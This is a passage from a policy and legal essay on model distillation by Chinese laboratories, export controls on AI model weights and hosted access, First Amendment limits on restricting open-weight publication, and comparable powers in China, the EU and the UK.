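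Treasury sanctions are harsher, but they also require stronger evidence, at least under the 2023 act. The United States already lists Alibaba, one of the accused companies, separately as a "Chinese military company", and Alibaba is contesting this in court, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That designation doesn't depend on distillation, and it didn't keep Alibaba from using Claude.

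Congress could avoid the argument about trade secrets by creating a specific offence, such as using false identities to collect a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. The law would need an exception for researchers who test models at scale, since their traffic can look similar.

A developer might also sue American companies that offer a distilled model to their customers. Trade-secret law can make a company liable for using a secret if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. But the developer would have to show that a particular secret is now in the distilled model's weights. Few cloud companies could check this, and a loose standard would punish them for a foreign laboratory's conduct. Entity listing would not help the developer, because it restricts what Americans send to a company and does not ban them from using its published products.

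### Moonshot's Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. Its strong performance and low price set off a fall in American technology shares. Moonshot was then preparing to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange at a reported valuation of about $50 billion, according to Singh, *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

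Within days, Kratsios alleged on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American law bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used more of them in Thailand. He also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports both claims. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House.

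The claim about Fable is hard to fit with the dates. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June, and then not again until 1 July, so Moonshot had at most about three weeks of ordinary access before K3 came out. This access came far too late to shape the long pre-training of such a large model. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the final stage of training, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new model shows how fast a laboratory can change which model it copies. But Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim, because its account of Moonshot's campaign names Opus and its only case involving Fable is Z.ai's failed attempt.

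There is better evidence that Moonshot copied other American models. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. OpenAI also told reporters that it had disrupted an effort to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and that part of the activity came from people associated with Moonshot. Kratsios was therefore probably right that Moonshot distilled American models on a large scale, though he may have misidentified which one mattered for K3.

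The day after Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft". Kratsios called ordinary distillation "vital" to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the distinction between ordinary distillation and theft as a possible basis for acting against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general. BIS was also investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips.

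Four months later, the government had not acted on the threat. When Reuters asked on 17 November what the government was doing, the Commerce Department pointed to Bessent's July post. No listing of Moonshot or sanction against it for distillation has been confirmed since then. Diplomacy may explain some of the restraint, since Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in September and see him again in Shenzhen in November, and China's Commerce Ministry had promised "resolute countermeasures".

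The November rule on rented computing power doesn't mention distillation, but it hurt Moonshot. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

If the government lists Moonshot, the chips would be a safer justification than distillation. A company based in China that buys GB300 servers without a licence has broken a specific rule, and officials can prove it with invoices and serial numbers. Renting the chips in Thailand was less clearly forbidden in July. To list Moonshot for distillation, officials would have to argue that collecting a model's answers is contrary to national security, and the legal standard is loose enough that they would probably succeed. A sanction for trade-secret theft would be much harder to justify, because officials would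 have to identify the secret.

### Ordinary use or a security threat

Anthropic sells answers, and customers may use most of them as they like. A company that buys answers and trains a model on them has arguably only broken its contract, for which the usual remedy is a closed account or a lawsuit. Suing is awkward for American developers because they trained their own models on other people's writing. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case (Fortune, 2026). Copyright doesn't help the developers much, because American law generally doesn't protect text that has no human author.

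The objection is strong against the claim that all distillation is theft, but weaker against the campaigns that Anthropic describes. American trade-secret law lets a company reverse engineer a product it bought honestly, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresentation, and paying for them with stolen cards is a separate crime. The scale of the copying can also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had someone use a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that this could be improper even though anyone could ask for a single quote.

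A developer would still have to show that it lost a secret. Hidden reasoning could well qualify because the developer deliberately keeps it from customers, but an ordinary answer probably would not, since anyone with a subscription can get one. A case against SenseTime would be harder still because it allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors who had collected them from other people's sessions, so it may never have lied to Anthropic or accepted Anthropic's terms to get them.

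If distillation gives the Chinese military a model with strong hacking skills and no safeguards, the harm to national security is the same whether or not the answers count as property or the laboratory broke a contract. The campaigns also gave people in China direct access to Claude, so Anthropic's ban could fail before anybody trained a model. In one such case, a Moonshot customer whose questions went to Claude wanted help deciding whether a man under video surveillance was behaving abnormally. Anthropic believes the customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

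But Anthropic imposed the ban itself. No American law generally forbade it to sell Chinese laboratories access to a hosted model, and the June order was Commerce's only support for the disputed theory that an answer is a "release" of the model. It is odd to sanction a foreign company for evading a restriction that the government never imposed. If officials think access by these laboratories is dangerous, Congress should authorise a ban that names them and applies to every American developer. Evading the ban would then itself be an offence, and prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone stole a trade secret.

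Until then, the government can fairly sanction a laboratory for organised fraud that gives it security-relevant abilities, but it should have to prove more than a large number of queries. Independent technical experts could examine the developer's logs in confidence and report whether the accounts belong to the laboratory, what it collected, and whether it used that material for training. The laboratory should get a summary and a chance to respond before a listing takes effect. A few weeks' delay would do little harm, since the answers the laboratory has already collected cannot be recovered and the developer can block its accounts in the meantime.

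## Openly published weights and free speech

Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online on 27 July 2026. Since then, nobody has needed a false account, a stolen password or a jailbreak to use the model. A government that wants to keep a published model from an adversary has no provider to give orders to and no secret file to protect. In the United States, the export rules also exempt published material, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may forbid officials to stop an American developer from publishing.

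Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once they are openly published. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, according to the National Law Review. A government therefore has to decide whether to restrict a model before its release, when it knows least about what people will do with it.

### The exclusion for published material

Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), unclassified software or technology counts as "published" and falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This can happen through a public library, an open conference, or a website that anyone can visit. The section does not require a developer to ask permission before posting a model's weights.

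If an American developer keeps a finished model's weights on its own servers, they are subject to the EAR, and the developer would need a licence to email them to a Chinese military-intelligence unit. If the developer posts the weights on a public website, the unit can download them without either party breaking the EAR. Anyone may then send the unit another copy.

The exemption covers only what the developer posted. If a company trains the published model further on its own data and keeps the result private, that result is new technology and is subject to the EAR. The rules also restrict some kinds of help regardless of the item involved, so an American engineer who helped the unit adapt the published model for intelligence work could need a licence.

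The exemption for published weights puts a heavier burden on developers that are careful about who receives them. A developer that gives its weights only to vetted universities, which promise not to pass them on, hasn't published them. It therefore has to check the export rules for each foreign recipient, which it wouldn't have to do if it posted the weights for anyone to download.

It is less clear how § 734.7 applies when a developer posts weights with conditions attached. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer K3, and that Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause. A limit on selling the model as a service probably does not count as a restriction on passing on the file, but an American developer that wants to rely on § 734.7 would still be safer without such a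 limit.

BIS could try to stop a release the week before it happens by sending the developer an is-informed letter while the weights are still private. The developer would argue that posting a file publicly takes it outside the EAR, and BIS would reply that uploading a private file for foreigners to download is itself an export. The developer has the stronger argument, because § 734.7 lists posting on a public website as a way of publishing.

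A surer method would be for BIS to rewrite the exemption for published material, which is its own regulation. ECRA lets the bureau change its regulations without consulting the public. BIS already excludes some encryption software and files that can be used directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. It might need only a paragraph to exclude the weights of models with certain hacking abilities as well. The main obstacle would then be the First Amendment.

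### Policy from 2024 to late 2026

The government first asked for formal advice on open weights in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, invited comments. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that one comment, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned that courts might find a First Amendment problem in export controls on publishing weights. In July 2024 the agency advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. It recommended that officials collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

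Six months later, BIS limited its new control on weights to closed models because it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Politics also played a part. Just Security cites the backlash against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to meet safety requirements that an open release could rarely satisfy. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

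Kimi K3 renewed debate over restricting open AI models in July 2026. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to a blanket ban. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* reports that a senior official did not rule out executive action.

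The administration then reversed course. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told American developers that the new voluntary testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, says American open-weight models are also exempt, though officials may want to review some later if their abilities increase sharply. The same month, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

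In November BIS repealed the control on closed weights as well. According to Sharma, Congress's restrictions apply to the government's own purchasing and use. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

Exempting Chinese open models from testing loses little, because Chinese laboratories were very unlikely to give the White House an unreleased model. Exempting American open models is harder to defend. Developers can't withdraw published weights if a test result arrives late, as they can with a hosted model, so open models most need testing before release. An official could reply that the tests are meant for the most advanced models, and that open models are still weaker than the best closed ones. That is a reason to clear most open models quickly, but not to exempt them all, because a review that begins after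 publication would be too late to stop the first one strong enough to be dangerous.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for mandatory government review of both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August that any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. He may be right about detailed technical rules, but a duty to show officials a model before posting it would not become outdated as quickly.

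The argument about Chinese models is partly about protecting American users from hidden flaws and American companies from a cheap competitor. A ban on using K3 in America could do both, but it would not keep K3 from the Chinese army or Iran. To keep an open model from an adversary, the United States has to stop the developer from publishing it, and it can reliably do that only if the developer is subject to American law.

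### The industry letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 signatories by 2 August, credits Microsoft with organising the letter and considers it an attempt to prevent a ban.

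Most of the signatories would lose money from restrictions. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many signatories want to weaken the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites a *New York Times* claim that OpenAI was privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. If so, OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it opposes restrictions.

The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own, lower prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and because each of a few closed models would be a single point of failure.

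The point about defenders is a good one, and the June order made it stronger. A power company that was using Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own systems lost access overnight, whereas a model running on the company's own machines would have kept working.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers release a fixed version, and users install it to protect themselves. An attacker who has a model's weights has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests. Outside researchers can find more of an open model's problems, as the letter's supporters expect, but they can't make everyone install the fix.

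The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a hosted model, which the provider can withdraw after the first serious incident. With published weights, the government has lost its best chance to act by the time anyone demonstrates harm. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" but don't explain what evidence would justify a restriction.

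### Where export controls can still act

Joe Khawam, one of the lawyers who doubted that export law fits hosted models, is more hopeful about open-weight models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026), he accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

American law offers a few possible points of control. The earliest is before publication, when BIS has authority over the weights and the developer is easy to find. The next is access to computing power. A foreign company needs chips to run a published model, just as a thief needs them to run a stolen one. The November rule on rented chips applies the same way in both cases and has the same weakness.

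BIS can also restrict skilled help with adapting published models. A foreign military that wants to adapt one may need engineers, private training data or a better unpublished version. All of these can come under the EAR even though the original weights do not. A control on help would hinder China least, because it has plenty of engineers, and would hinder North Korea or a small militia more.

The administration has also considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma. This would do little to keep the models from an adversary, because a Chinese agency doesn't need an American cloud company to run a model made in China. It could, however, reduce what American customers pay Moonshot. Sharma thinks the more important contest is over which country's models everyone else builds on. Because a country that adopts a model will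 want the next version, she wants the United States to offer its own open models and affordable computing power.

Just Security predicts that any export controls on open models would be porous, a more pessimistic view than Khawam's. It recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risk, for instance by giving some users access before others. This fits the technical facts better than trying to sort downloaders by nationality. But if the government makes that choice, a developer that disagrees will go to court.

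### What the code cases decided

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when officials restrict speech because of what it expresses. The restriction must then be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny when officials restrict something because of what it does and affect speech only incidentally. In that case, the restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden speech much more than necessary.

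The cases about computer code began with export controls on encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing code, but required a licence for the same code in electronic form.

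Both men won, though Bernstein's victory didn't last. Later disputes were over a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs and over files for making guns on a 3D printer.

| Case | What the government or court restricted | Outcome | Force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bernstein** (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Publishing encryption source code without a licence | Two of three judges held that the source code was speech and the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint | None as precedent; the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case |
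| **Junger** (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Posting encryption source code online without a licence | Source code is protected, but the government could still justify its rules under intermediate scrutiny | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| **Corley** (Second Circuit, 2001) | Posting the program that unlocks DVDs | Code is speech, but a court may ban this program for what it does | Binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
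| **Defense Distributed** (Fifth Circuit, 2016) | Posting files for printed guns without permission | Two of three judges refused to let the company post the files while its case continued, without deciding whether they were speech | Binding in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, but only on that narrow point |

People who say "code is speech" usually have Bernstein in mind. A Ninth Circuit panel compared source code to a mathematician's equations, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the court never issued a replacement. Judges still cite Bernstein for its reasoning, as Rozenshtein notes, but they don't have to follow it. That includes federal judges in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit and is where most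 American frontier developers are based.

Junger is the safer precedent, but it gives publishers less protection. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules, and said that national security could outweigh Junger's interest in posting his code. In Corley, the judges agreed that the program was speech but upheld the film studios' court order against it.

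The gun case most resembles a case about weights in that publication can't be undone. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a plastic pistol in 2013, and the State Department told it to take them down because foreigners could download them. The company sued and asked to post the files while the case went on. The majority reasoned that wrongly refusing would cause the company some delay, while wrongly agreeing would leave the files online for good. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a model's weights.

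The State Department later agreed to let the company publish, several states sued to stop it, and in 2020 the government moved control of most such files to Commerce. The gun exception in § 734.7 comes from that move. BIS has therefore already claimed the power to require a licence to post a file on the public internet when a machine can use it directly to make something dangerous.

All four cases concerned things that people had written or designed. Nobody writes a model's weights, and none of these courts had to decide whether that makes a difference.

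### Whether weights are speech

Alan Rozenshtein argues in a 2024 article that source code earned free speech protection because people use it to exchange ideas, while weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but even an expert can't learn what a model will say by reading billions of numbers. Weights are therefore closer to object code, which programmers seldom read. He says courts have wisely not extended the same protection to object code.

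Rozenshtein anticipates the objection that weights are speech because people can learn from studying them. He answers with an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to show him how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If a thing were speech just because people could learn about it by examining it, everything would be speech.

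He allows some exceptions. If a developer published weights to protest regulation, a court would have to consider that message. Users may also have a right to use a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. But most people use models without having the weights, so a ban on publishing weights would leave that right largely intact.

Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield take the argument further in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a defence of the California bill. They argue that developers build a model to say almost anything, including things the developers don't know or believe, so its answers aren't the developers' message either. They would still consider a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government unconstitutional. But they think a rule about dangerous abilities regulates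 what weights do and usually has to pass intermediate scrutiny at most. They compare it to a ban on fires during a dry summer, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies while it lasts.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, distinguishes a model's weights from the algorithms that run it. He accepts that algorithms are instructions and deserve only intermediate protection. But he argues that weights are data, and that a language model's weights represent an enormous collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a website's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression, even when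 algorithms do the selecting and arranging. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the selection of training data differently.

He also doesn't think it matters that people can't read weights, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either and the music is still protected. He thinks weights carry a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

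Paradis is right that unreadable files can be speech. But a music disc is protected because playing it gives the listener the song the musician recorded, whereas running a model gives the user text that nobody wrote, in answer to a question its developer never saw. The developer's choices influence that text, and if officials banned a model for the political slant of its output, Paradis's argument should succeed easily. It is much less persuasive when they act because a model can break into a power company's network. That ability has little to do with anyone's point of view, and Paradis accepts that the government may target hazardous uses and capabilities more directly.

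The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because neither Rozenshtein's approach nor Paradis's settles whether the government wins. Intermediate scrutiny still requires a real interest and a restriction that fits it. Some laws that protect national security have survived strict scrutiny, as Paradis notes. Under either test, a judge would want to know what the model can do that other public models can't.

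### Licensing before publication

The timing of an order can matter as much as the legal test a court applies. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone has heard it, because a censor can suppress something without the public ever learning what it was. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would damage national security.

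The government has occasionally succeeded in blocking the publication of technical information. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information. The order is weak precedent because no higher court ruled on it. Still, the case shows how quickly a restraint becomes pointless once someone else publishes the information.

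Requiring a licence to publish weights is a prior restraint if weights are speech, and an ordinary export control if they aren't. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and concludes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is good advice for a government that expects to be sued, since a judge who finds that weights are speech might still uphold a licensing system with those protections.

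The Supreme Court described the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court ruled that the board could delay a film only for a short, fixed time, and had to either approve it or go to court. The board had to prove its case in court, and the court had to decide quickly. Courts also require licensing officials to follow definite standards, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. The Bernstein judges objected to the encryption rules partly because the rules lacked both clear standards and adequate procedures.

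An is-informed letter would do badly under *Freedman*. The June letter to Anthropic had no expiry date and set no standard for granting a licence. It left Anthropic to apply and wait, and ECRA rules out the usual kind of lawsuit. Courts might tolerate that for a hosted service, but a similar letter forbidding a developer to publish weights would invite a judge to apply *Freedman* in full.

### Two orders about the same file

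Suppose an American developer has trained but not yet released a model that can find serious flaws in the software power stations use. The Commerce Secretary is considering two orders that cover the same model weights. One would forbid the developer to publish the weights, and the other would forbid it to send them to a particular laboratory in Shenzhen that works for the Chinese military.

| If the court thinks | Forbidding publication | Forbidding the transfer to the laboratory |
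|---|---|---|
| **Weights are mainly machine instructions** | Probably lawful if the danger is real and the order no broader than it needs to be | Almost certainly lawful |
| **Weights are fully protected speech** | Probably unlawful without strong evidence of grave and imminent harm | Probably lawful if officials can show what the laboratory would do with them |
| **The question is open** | At serious risk without a short time limit and a quick hearing | Likely to survive, and safer with the same protections |

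The order about the laboratory is more likely to survive than a publication ban, whichever view the court takes. The developer can still publish the weights, sell access, write papers and give the file to anyone but the laboratory. The order doesn't keep any American from learning anything. Officials can also support it with evidence about one laboratory, such as its contracts with the army, whereas a publication ban requires them to predict what unknown people around the world will do.

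An order against sending weights to a particular foreign laboratory also has better precedents than a ban on posting them online. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping foreign terrorist organisations, even when the help was training in how to use international law peacefully. The Court stressed that Americans could still say whatever they liked if they didn't coordinate with the banned groups. Lawfare's essay cites restrictions on such help as a reason to think that AI safety rules would survive even if weights were partly speech. The comparison isn't perfect, since Congress wrote that ban and a laboratory is not a terrorist group, but sending a file to one chosen recipient is much closer to the help the Court considered than posting it online is. The laboratory itself has no First Amendment rights, because the Court held in 2020 that foreign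 organisations abroad don't have any.

The export rules also favour the government when someone privately transfers unpublished weights to a foreign laboratory. BIS was created to control this sort of transaction, so no one has to argue about § 734.7 or what counts as an export.

An order that bars a developer from sending weights to a named laboratory is easier to defend, but it is also much easier to get around. If the developer may still publish the weights, the laboratory can download them. BIS could try to ban publication meant to reach the laboratory, but it would then have to prove the developer's intent. An order about a named recipient is useful mainly against developers that want to keep their weights secret, and few of those would send them to the Chinese military.

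A government that wants to stop a dangerous open release therefore needs the order that is harder to defend. It could improve its chances by banning only the release of the weights, leaving the developer free to publish its research, its source code and a weaker version of the model. It could also let the developer give the full model to power companies so that they can repair their software first. The order should expire after a few weeks unless a judge renews it. It should end at once if someone else publishes a model with the same ability, because it would then restrict an American developer's speech without keeping that ability from anyone.

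## Powers in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, where an American order against publication would not apply. The Chinese government proposed its own export controls on such models in October 2026. The European Union and the United Kingdom also have laws that could apply to models, but they produce far fewer of them. According to National Law Review, Stanford's AI Index credits American organisations with 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones with 35, while no other country had more than eight.

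The table compares five powers.

| Power | Weights | Hosted access | Trigger | Who decides | Use on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China: export catalogue (October 2026 draft)** | Yes, above any one of three thresholds | No | The model's size, ranking, training data or purpose | Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology | Registration by DeepSeek and MiniMax |
| **China: Export Control Law (2020)** | Yes, through a list or an end-use control | Possibly, as a service | A risk to "national security and interests", among others | Commerce Ministry, for dual-use items | Unclear |
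| **EU: dual-use regulation (2021)** | Through an end-use control or a national list | Only some answers, if any | Mainly weapons of mass destruction, or a narrow set of military uses | Each member state | Unclear |
| **UK: export control** | Through an end-use control | Only some answers, if any | Includes use by an embargoed country's military, police or security forces | Business and Trade Secretary | Unclear |
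| **UK: National Security and Investment Act (2021)** | Yes, if someone acquires rights over them | Doubtful | An acquisition that threatens national security | A Cabinet Office minister | Unclear |

### China's catalogue of controlled technology

Since 2001 the Chinese government has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Commerce Ministry added AI technologies including speech recognition, text recognition and personalised recommendations, as Taipei Times (2020) reported. ByteDance might then have needed Beijing's permission to include its recommendation technology in a sale.

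Chinese officials considered much tighter controls in mid-2026. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that they met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to closed and open-weight models, possibly including unreleased ones. FDD, an American think tank that favours a hard line on China, describes a tiered plan with simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones (FDD, 2026).

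The draft that two ministries published on 16 October is milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A developer would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, which includes its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of these tests:

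- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how much people use it.

The compute threshold is the one BIS chose in 2025, but it would not have covered any Chinese model when the draft came out. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter count works better for China because its developers, who are short of chips, build models that use only a small part of their weights on each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and, going by its name, uses 95 billion on each token. It already exceeds the parameter threshold, but by the formula given earlier, Alibaba would have to train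 it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

Only four Chinese models did so in October, including Kimi K3. A developer could stay under the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, though the ranking test might still cover it. That test is very loose, since the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count and a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone.

The draft also controls some models regardless of their size. It would ban the export of any model trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive official category, and require a licence for most models trained on "important data". According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model could be exempt from the licence requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer met conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing that data.

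The ministries would set separate rules for hacking tools. They would ban exports of AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical systems, above stated thresholds, but only require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws. This distinction is sensible in principle but hard to apply to a general model such as Fable 5, which did both kinds of work.

### Hosted access and open release under the Chinese draft

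The Chinese ministry's position on hosted access is almost the opposite of the one in Lutnick's June letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated hosted access as a release. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Sending weights to a customer's servers in Brazil would therefore be an export, but answering the customer's questions through an API, an app or a website would not, according to the official explanation in Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

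This is clearer than the American position and better for customers. It also means the Chinese government could not use the catalogue to stop a foreign spy who jailbreaks a Chinese model over the internet. It could presumably still tell a domestic company to close the spy's account, but only under some other power.

The draft is also lenient on open release. It excludes AI technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for publishing restricted technology, so a developer could publish almost as soon as it applies. ChinaTalk suggests that some developers may hurry to publish before the rule is final. Still, the rule is stricter than in the United States, where developers need no licence to publish. If Chinese officials later decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, the licensing system will already give them advance notice of releases, and they would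 only have to make approval less automatic. This matters because Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreigner take control of it. This includes licensing weights to a foreign company. A week later, Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTalk does not list either company among the developers with a model above two trillion parameters, so they may have registered because of the ranking test, or out of caution.

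That is the only reported use of the new system on leading developers, and the ministries let both go ahead. Nobody has reported a refusal. The licence requirements were still in draft when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) appeared on 20 November, five days after the comment period closed.

The rule on foreign control reflects the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese government reversed the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence, even if the company has moved abroad. China is therefore developing controls that apply outside its borders, although its Commerce Ministry condemned the American control on model weights in January 2025 for "extending extraterritorial jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S.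 restrictions on AI exports* (2025).

Chinese officials say the catalogue does not target any country. In that respect it resembles the American category of "foreign person" more than a list of adversaries. A developer would need a licence to send restricted weights to a university in either Pakistan or the United States, although the ministry promises easier treatment for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China supports.

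### China's Export Control Law

China's stronger emergency power comes from the Export Control Law of 2020, which is separate from the catalogue. The law covers services as well as goods and technology, so officials might be able to restrict hosted access without having to resolve the question, debated in American law, of whether an answer "releases" a model. They can also impose temporary controls on an unlisted item for up to two years, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet.

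Under the law's end-use control, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has been told by officials that the export might endanger national security or interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or be used for terrorism. "National security and interests" could cover almost any serious jailbreak. The law also has its own version of the deemed-export rule, which applies when a Chinese person or organisation gives a controlled item to a foreigner.

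The Commerce Ministry used this law on 30 November 2026 to control exports of certain legged robots. The order also covers software designed for them, including systems for collecting data and training models, according to HK01's *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制 涉軍民兩用涵蓋7項關鍵指標* (2026). The ministry could issue a similar order for general-purpose models with little legal difficulty.

Researchers can also take technical knowledge abroad when they travel. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. People who depend on official goodwill tend to follow informal advice like this, and courts have nothing to review.

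### The European Union

The European Union's dual-use regulation (2021/821) sets common rules, but national authorities issue the export licences. Under Article 2, exporting includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the Union and "making available in an electronic form" that software or technology to someone outside it. A French developer that put its model's weights on a private server for a customer in Brazil to download would be exporting them even if the customer never did so.

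An item needs an export licence only if a list or an end-use control covers it. The European Union's common list, as revised in 2025, has no entry for model weights. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2024 that the European Commission was finishing a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls. The 2025 revision added quantum computers and more chip-making equipment instead.

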